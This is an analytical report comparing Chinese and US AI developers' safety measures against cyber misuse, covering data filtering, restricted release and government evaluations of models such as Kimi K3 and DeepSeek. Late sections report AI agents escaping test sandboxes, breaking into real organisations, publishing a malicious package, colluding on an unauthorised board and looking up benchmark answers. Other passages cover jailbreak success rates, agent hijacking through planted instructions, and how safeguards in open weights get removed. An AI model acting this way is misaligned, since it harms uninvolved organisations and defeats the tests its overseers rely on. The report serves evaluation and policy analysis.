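In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something does not exist. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, and two native Chinese speakers checked for safety frameworks published only in Mandarin. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

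Companies incorporated in China built five of the 30 agents, and only one of those five, from Z.AI, had a safety framework. Across all 30 agents, 15 had one. The researchers note that the Chinese companies may comply with more standards than they document publicly. With only five agents, one more framework would also double the Chinese share from 20% to 40%.

The same index shows that most US companies publish very little too. Only five of the 30 agents came with internal safety results. Companies incorporated in the United States built 21 of the 30, so at least 16 American agents had none. The index lists information in all eight of its safety categories for Anthropic's Claude Code, and in only one for the agents from Moonshot and Manus, a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands. But many of the American agents come from business software companies that build on someone else's model.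 Only a few frontier developers regularly publish safety results, so it would be misleading to credit the practice to US companies in general.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an expert panel gave eight companies letter grades on areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that no company scored above a C and that all three Chinese companies scored in the D range, with Alibaba lowest at D-minus. The institute released a newer edition in July 2026, so these grades are best read as a baseline for late 2025.

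Companies seem to have lost marks here for missing documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no public safety framework, and both received a failing grade in that area. If a company had a strict framework but never published it, the AI Agent Index would write "None found", and the AI Safety Index would probably give the company a failing grade. A failing grade gives companies a reason to publish, but readers can't tell from it whether a company has weak rules or unpublished ones.

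The panel's reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and said these gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures. A poor overall grade can therefore hide an area where Chinese practice is ahead.

The two indexes also disagree about Z.AI. The AI Agent Index credits it with a framework, while Asia Financial reports that the institute found none. They may be counting different things. The AI Agent Index accepts broad company standards, such as Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, as well as frontier safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Z.AI could therefore be credited for a general statement of principles that sets no such thresholds, so its entry is not good evidence that it has kept its Seoul promise.

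## Comparing limits built into models and their release

A limit built into a model can protect people even if its developer publishes little about it. Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers tried to make their newest models less useful to hackers. Moonshot and Tencent removed hacking material from training, Alibaba kept its flagship's weights private, and Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing a model. US developers also limited their strongest models in 2026, mainly by choosing who could use them.

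### How data filtering works

A developer that filters its training data must first decide what to remove. This is hard in cybersecurity, because a single web page may explain how a software flaw works, how to exploit it and how to fix it. The developer must then find the unwanted material. There is too much training data for people to read, so software scores each document and discards those that score above a chosen cut-off.

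Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 2,000 that teach hacking (these numbers are invented). A filter that catches 95% of them removes 1,900 and misses 100. If the filter also wrongly discards 1% of the harmless documents, it removes 9,980 harmless documents, about five times the number of hacking documents it removes. A stricter cut-off would catch more of the remaining 100, but it would discard more ordinary programming material and could make the model worse at programming.

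The developer has to repeat this work at each stage of training. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous general collection of text, and in mid-training from a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A task that rewards breaking into a practice server can teach a model to hack even if it has read nothing about hacking, so the developer has to remove such tasks as well as documents.

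To find out whether the filter worked, the developer can train a similar version without it and give both versions the same tests. The filtered model should do worse at hacking and about as well at everything else.

#### Why filtering matters more for open weights

A downloaded model doesn't include the filters that run on a company's servers, and the refusals trained into it are easy to remove. Steph Guerra of RAND, a US research organisation, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that colleagues there tested several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned.

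In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Some of those hackers may have used DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have banned them, but it cannot ban people from using a downloaded copy. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

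### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's usual training included cyber-related text in the mid-training data and vulnerability-research tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding material.

In Moonshot's own unverified cyber test, K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. Its failure rate was twice as high, but its success rate was only about a tenth lower. Which difference matters more depends on the attack.

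The difference is small for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, K3.1 Pro would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version. The difference is larger for an attack that needs several exploits in a row. The chance that five exploits all work would be 35% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 61% for the unfiltered version. These figures are only a rough guide, since some flaws are much harder to exploit than others and a model that fails once on a hard flaw may keep failing.

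K3.1 Pro outscored its predecessor, Kimi K3, so filtering slowed the growth of Moonshot's cyber capability but didn't reverse it. One likely reason is that, as Maier notes, K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further. Filtering the later stages of training can't remove what K3 had already learned. K3's weights are also public.

#### What Moonshot was trying to avoid

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. The company's own results give some idea of what this meant in practice. The table shows the unfiltered score and scores from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the technology site IT之家 (ITHome). ExploitBench and ExploitGym also test the ability to exploit software flaws. A dash means Moonshot gave no score.

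| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Similar version without the measures | 90.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 100 | 42.4 |

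K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest rival open-weight model on the internal test, but would have scored higher without the measures. By its own measurements, Moonshot therefore met its aim, at least among the open models it tested.

But Moonshot's aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" is relative, like DeepSeek's tiers. If DeepSeek or anyone else publishes a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model than K3.1 Pro without extending the frontier. The aim would be looser still if "absolute frontier" includes closed models, since the US models in the table score well above K3.1 Pro on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot accepts K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws but says it does so less well than other advanced models.

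The ExploitBench scores aren't a reliable measure of how much K3.1 Pro improved on K3, because the two tests may have used different settings. Moonshot scored K3.1 Pro at 74.7%, while UK and US government testers scored K3 at 32%, according to TechInformed.

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. Few people can run the model at home because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. That size will stop a casual hacker with a gaming computer, but a criminal group with enough money could rent the hardware.

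### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent gave more detail than Moonshot about what it took out. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, the company said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* that the company had excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses.

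Tencent's own security specialists then examined the model and reported no evidence of "higher risks" that people could use it to hack software or defeat its protections. It isn't clear what they compared the risks with. If they compared Hy4 with other available models, this is another relative finding, and Hy4 could still be a capable hacking tool.

Tencent concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biology experiments meaningfully easier to carry out. The model knows a lot of biology but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. The exclusions Tencent named all concern cybersecurity. Its case for biology appears to depend on the model's limited ability, and a later model may be more capable.

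On 20 November, Tencent published the weights and safety report it had promised. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) lists a safety evaluation card among the files. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that the card gives results for cybersecurity and biology, and that two of Tencent's own security labs, Xuanwu and Keen, found no obvious risk from offensive capabilities.

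People who downloaded Hy4 could read its card on the day the weights appeared, but people who used it through Tencent's services had to wait 16 days for the card. Tencent had specialist laboratories check the model, which is better than leaving the job to the product team, but those laboratories belong to Tencent, which wanted to release the model.

Press accounts of Hy4 don't mention an unfiltered version for comparison. Without one, a good result for Hy4 could be due to filtering, or the model may never have been very good at hacking. Moonshot's 90.5% figure lets readers estimate how much its filtering achieved.

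Tencent (2026) had already published an earlier version, Hy4 preview, on 28 August, with the same number of parameters. It is unclear whether Tencent trained the preview with the same exclusions. If it did not, an attacker can download the preview instead.

### Z.AI's warnings and Alibaba's closed flagship

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after carrying out security reviews and alerting organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. This gave the organisations a chance to fix those flaws before anyone could download the model.

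Such warnings protect only the systems they cover. After its release, GLM-5.3 can look for flaws in other software, including software that nobody had written in August. GLM-5.3 also scored well below K3.1 Pro on all three exploit tests in Moonshot's results, so Z.AI had to deal with a weaker dangerous capability than Moonshot did.

Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, although people can still download smaller Qwen models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba also reduced the flagship's offensive abilities and improved its defensive ones. They don't explain how, so it is hard to tell whether Alibaba filtered the training data or trained the model to refuse.

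Keeping the weights private gives Alibaba more control over misuse, but it isn't clear that safety was the reason. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max behind an API in 2025, long before the current worry about hacking, and a company can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can run. The draft export controls gave it another reason to be careful with its most advanced weights. The protection is the same whatever the motive, but a company that closes a model for profit may release the weights of the next one if that becomes more profitable.

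### Restricted release in the United States

Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. It has restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that only a small number of companies could use Mythos 5, through Glasswing, a programme that helps makers of critical infrastructure find and patch flaws in their software. Fable 5, which Anthropic built from Mythos 5, is more widely available.

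OpenAI restricts some of GPT-6 Astra's functions. In September 2026, it said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

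OpenAI had set out the general approach before Astra. Its models' success rate in hacking competitions had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it decided to treat future models as if they could support sophisticated attacks. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* describes a system that monitors requests and either blocks suspicious ones or passes them to a less capable model. Security professionals would get different levels of access for defensive work.

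US developers use similar methods in biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

These measures don't stop everyone. The same article cites University of Cambridge research from July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, for combat operations, designing explosive devices and propaganda. This is evidence against assuming that a closed model is safe, although the militants used generally available products rather than a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

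### Remove the knowledge, refuse the request or restrict the user

Most of these measures work by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, refusing dangerous requests or restricting who can use the model.

| Method | Example from 2026 | What happens once the weights are public | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the knowledge | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 | It lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material | The filter misses documents, or the model works out the skill from general coding |
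| Refuse the request | The public version of GPT-6 Astra | Server filters disappear, and further training can remove learned refusals | A user disguises the request |
| Restrict the user | Mythos 5 and the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | It no longer works | The company approves the wrong person, or someone steals the weights |

Alibaba's closed flagship falls between the last two rows of the table. Keeping the weights private prevents users from modifying the model but doesn't involve vetting each customer, which Anthropic does for Mythos 5. Z.AI's warnings don't fit the table, because they change the systems an attacker might target rather than the model.

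A company can combine these methods. Moonshot, for instance, can block requests and ban accounts on its own service, which runs the filtered model. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro avoids those controls but still gets a model trained with less hacking practice.

The developers' choices follow largely from how they release their models. A company that publishes weights can't check who uses them, so filtering training data is one of its few remaining safeguards. A company that sells access can instead leave the knowledge that filtering would remove in the model and decide who may use it. US companies may also filter their training data, but they rely less on filtering.

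In 2026, leading developers in both countries converged more in purpose than in method. They decided that some cyber capabilities were too dangerous to give to everyone. A user of Mythos 5 gets nearly all of the model's ability after passing a check, while anyone with enough hardware can run a somewhat weaker K3.1 Pro without one. Alibaba's decision is the closest Chinese match for US practice, but also the easiest to explain by commercial motives.

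The two approaches also differ in what a developer can do after a failure. Anthropic can close a customer's account the same day it discovers that the customer has misused Mythos 5, but if Moonshot discovers that its filter missed something important, it can fix the problem only in its next model.

### How long filtering lasts

Bengio and colleagues cite the best evidence for filtering, a tenfold advantage over defences added after training. That is a strong result, but those defences are weak. Suppose an attacker can remove a model's refusals for $200 (an invented figure). If retraining a filtered model cost ten times as much, the attacker would need $2,000, which would deter a teenager but not a criminal gang.

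The effects of filtering probably last longer in biology than in hacking. Some dangerous biology depends on specific results from specialist papers, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work them out. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Hacking is also easier to train, since a program can immediately check whether an exploit worked and reward the model automatically. An attacker with enough computing power could use that feedback to restore a model's hacking skill.

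An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Agents can search the web and read documents while they work, and K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. A user could give it several manuals on exploiting software and ask it to follow them. A model that has not been trained to use these techniques would probably use them less well, but it would have the information.

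A developer could measure how long its filter lasts by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible. For K3.1 Pro, the most useful measurement would be how much further training it takes to raise the score from 81.0% back to 90.5%. The filter would offer little protection against a serious attacker if this took a few hours on rented machines, but a great deal if it took months. There is no mention of such a test in the coverage of K3.1 Pro or Hy4. TechNode reports that Tencent provides resources for further training along with Hy4's weights, which is normal for an open release but also saves an attacker some work.

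Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not remove the risk completely. This seems about right, because filtering makes misuse harder for everyone who downloads a model, without anyone having to monitor them, but a determined attacker can probably still get around it.

### The cost to defenders

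Filtering can also hinder the people who defend computer systems. Security teams regularly attack their own networks to find weak points before criminals do. Tencent excluded material on this kind of testing from Hy4. A hospital testing its network would therefore get less help from Hy4 than from an unfiltered version, while a criminal could use another model.

Moonshot replies that open-weight models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect and protect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a good argument for publishing weights, since a hospital may not want to send its code to another company's servers. But it doesn't really answer the objection to filtering, because the model becomes less useful to that hospital as Moonshot removes more of its hacking ability. Moonshot can claim that K3.1 Pro is both safer and useful for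 defence partly because the model still succeeds on 81% of the exploit test.

Tencent tried to separate attack from defence in Hy4's training data. It kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs that show that a flaw is real. Defenders need these to decide which flaws to fix first. However, a proof of concept often works by triggering the flaw, so an attacker can sometimes develop it into a working exploit. Keeping this material made Hy4 more useful to defenders, but probably also left it with some knowledge that helps attackers.

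Restricting who can use a model avoids much of this problem, because approved defenders can have the strongest tools while everyone else gets a limited version. But defenders who aren't approved also get the limited version. Glasswing serves a small number of companies, and a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may never be invited. OpenAI planned to reduce this gap by offering Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and suggests repairs, free to selected open-source projects.

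## Testing whether the safeguards work

Moonshot and Tencent tested their own filtered models, so readers have to take the companies' word for the results. Government institutes and outside researchers have also tested several Chinese models. Their findings are better evidence but easy to misread, because a test can measure what a model is able to do, what it agrees to do, or what it does without being asked. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

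### Ability, refusals and unprompted behaviour

Evaluators measure ability by giving a model difficult tasks and removing whatever might hold it back. They measure refusals by sending requests the model should refuse and counting how many it answers. They measure unprompted behaviour by giving the model an ordinary job and watching for actions nobody requested, such as lying about its work or leaving the test environment.

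A related problem is agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads as it works. A hijacked agent might then send the user's passwords to a stranger. CAISI has described a public contest in which attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

A low score on a cyber test can come from weak ability or from good safeguards. Suppose two invented models, Elm and Fir, each get 100 hacking tasks.

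| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | 0 | 60 |
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 40 |
| Tasks solved | 30 | 30 |
| Success rate when it tries | 30% | 75% |

Elm and Fir each solve 30 out of 100 hacking tasks. Elm has no safeguards and is not very good at hacking. Fir is much better at hacking but usually refuses. Removing Fir's refusals might raise its score to about 75, compared with Elm's 30, assuming that the tasks it refused were no harder than the rest.

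Evaluators therefore switch off the filters around a model when they want to know the most it can do. Customers can't use the resulting score to judge how safe the public version is, because that version has its filters on.

Scores can also be too high. When CAISI read the transcripts of Cybench, a 40-task cyber test, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ. The US models had the worse record for unprompted behaviour on this test, though perhaps only because they were better at searching the web.

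### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack computers. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

They used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. The model earns marks for each stage it reaches, so a score of 32% means it earned about a third of the marks, not that it completed a third of the attacks. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

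The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2%, according to press reports |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
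| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Newspapers mostly reported the ExploitBench scores. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for top US models. The official text confirms K3's score, rounded to 32%, but doesn't include the US average or the US models' names. The average probably comes from the institutes' chart, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76.2% in its caption to that chart.

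The size of the gap depends heavily on which US models were included in the average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. All three are well below 76.2%, so the later average must include stronger models or reflect different settings. GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, from 21.4% to 24%. K3 was therefore far behind the best US models, but it may have been only six to nine points behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy.

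#### What K3's scores say about its safeguards

K3's low score reflects weak ability, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. K3 corresponds to Elm in the example above. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the filters around the closed US models for these tests, so the US scores also measure ability alone. The assessment is good evidence that K3 would help with an attack, but it doesn't show how often the public versions of the US models would.

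K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models that the institutes had tested earlier completed it in six and seven out of ten. An attacker needs a model that is good enough for the job, not necessarily the best one available. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, gives this as the main reason to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail.

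If K3's true success rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of getting through at least once. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

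This result was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test K3 more fully once its weights were public, using the same set of tests it had given GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The speed is still an improvement. Remler counted only three published US government assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, and each came out weeks or months after the model. People had the results for K3 before they could download the weights.

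### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured ability, refusals and resistance to hijacking in its first evaluation of DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

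| Measure | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows planted instructions | 12 times the US rate (R1-0528) | – |
| Attempts to steal login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Cybench tasks solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |

The last two rows come from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better. All the hijacking took place in a simulated workplace, where agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

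DeepSeek's models were weaker at hacking than GPT-5 but far more willing to help with it, so someone who looked only at the Cybench scores would have thought DeepSeek's models were safer.

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' online services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. The 94% figure therefore applies to a downloaded copy of R1-0528. DeepSeek's website has extra controls, and the company reported in its paper on R1 that these made a large difference.

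#### Objections to the design and the framing

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political attack on open models. He builds models that don't refuse requests, so he has a stake in the question, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

Hartford says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, so it couldn't tell whether a problem was specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. NIST's list includes gpt-oss, which is open, so the claim is wrong as stated. But one open model makes for a weak comparison, and the sample had no Llama or Mistral model. NIST's announcement also combines the four US models into a single figure of 8%, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did on its own. Hartford says gpt-oss-120b is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no test results.

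He also objects that nobody outside CAISI can repeat its private tests, which is a real drawback. The usual defence of private tests is that developers can train their models on public ones, and CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation gives some support for that. V4 Pro looked about as good as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included private tests. CAISI had committed to the set in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

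Hartford attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. He may well be right, but a company that builds a product on R1-0528 faces the same risk whatever the cause.

His point about the framing is his strongest. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The announcement put jailbreaks alongside prices, download numbers and Chinese government narratives, as if they were all one kind of problem. CAISI was also instructed to assess "adversary" systems in particular. The framing and instructions affect which models CAISI tests and which results it puts first, but they don't change how many requests R1-0528 answered. The joint assessment of K3 has no such language.

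#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. It used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answered different questions. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task gets a difficulty score, δ. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

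CAISI then scores ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap matters to a buyer, but it isn't evidence of whether V4 Pro's safeguards had improved since R1.

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more useful for that purpose because CAISI measured ability, refusals and hijacking separately, and included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its safeguard tests.

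GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with a clearly criminal purpose that CAISI sent it, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages. Defenders write exploits too, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to security teams. Still, GLM-5.2's refusals would do little to slow a capable attacker.

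GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would therefore score as badly on this test as one that gives correct ones.

GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. None of 31 published attacks worked on it. When CAISI generated new attacks with an automated system, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. Remler's report, from the month before, still applied the figure of 12 times to DeepSeek's agents in general. That figure describes R1-0528, a model from May 2025, and should not be generalized to Chinese models as a group.

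CAISI tested the US models for refusals and hijacking with the companies' filters on, as customers would use them. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no extra filters, as someone hosting them privately would. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a US online service and its own copy of GLM-5.2. Like any comparison of a closed model with a downloaded one, it can't show whether Z.AI trained its model less carefully than OpenAI did. CAISI warns that tests of Z.AI's online service might give different results.

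### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a wider range of risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using the yellow and red lines of the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The paper covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese (two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba), nine were American and one was French.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
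|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text, and turning a flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, dangerous knowledge, and refusals | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
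| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on a test | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow |
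| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line. The models that stood out for deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The sample included reasoning models from both countries, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini, so the type of model seems to have mattered more than the developer's country.

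R1-0528 was also in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which found that it answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The Shanghai laboratory placed it below even the warning line for cyberattacks. These results can both be right, because the Shanghai cyber tests measured whether the model could carry out an attack, while CAISI measured how often it complied with malicious requests.

The laboratory's tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge score what a model knows together with how often it refuses. A model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but refuses could therefore both look safe, as Elm and Fir did. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the refusals.

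The cyber result is now too old to be reassuring, because K3 completed a 32-step network attack a year after the laboratory finished testing. The laboratory had already noticed that safety was gradually getting worse in newer models for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The Shanghai laboratory is state-backed and set its own risk lines, so, like CAISI, it has a stake in the outcome. But its results don't obviously favour China. It placed every model from both countries below the yellow line on cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research.

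### Escapes from test environments in 2026

In summer 2026, models from both countries escaped their testing environments. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity research firm, said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, K3 did not try to break into any other company's website. Moonshot and UK AISI had not commented when the article appeared.

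The firm's chief executive said K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". UK AISI and CAISI had found K3 well below the leading models at hacking, but they agreed that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The escape is harder to interpret, since it depended on how secure the sandbox was as well as what K3 did.

The US incidents did more damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cyber evaluation. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. GPT-5 had done something similar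 on a much smaller scale when it looked up Cybench answers online.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious package Mythos 5 placed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. The Straits Times reports that a Meta model also escaped from testing.

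| Incident | Who made it public | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | An outside security firm | Left the sandbox, with no attempt on other companies' websites |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, and then OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations |

This table doesn't show that Chinese models behave better. The US models were better hackers, so they were more capable of breaking into a real company unasked. OpenAI was also running hundreds of agents, which gave them more chances to go wrong. We know about most of the US cases because the companies reported them. Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results, so a similar accident inside Alibaba or DeepSeek might never become public.

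Outsiders tested two DeepSeek models that autumn. In November, Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models, a finding about the model's ability rather than its safeguards. The Straits Times reported that Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash revealed safety gaps. A planned test of one model can't be compared directly with an accident involving hundreds of agents. To find out whether Chinese or US agents are more likely to do things they weren't asked to do, someone would have to give both the same job in the same sandbox.

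### A checklist for a fair comparison

A comparison of Chinese and US safeguards is fair only if the evaluator treats the models alike.

| Condition | What to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same date | When each developer released its model, and when the test took place | A result for R1-0528 in 2025 gets repeated as a fact about Chinese models in 2026 |
| Same access | Whether the evaluator used an online service or downloaded weights | CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, while Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's API |
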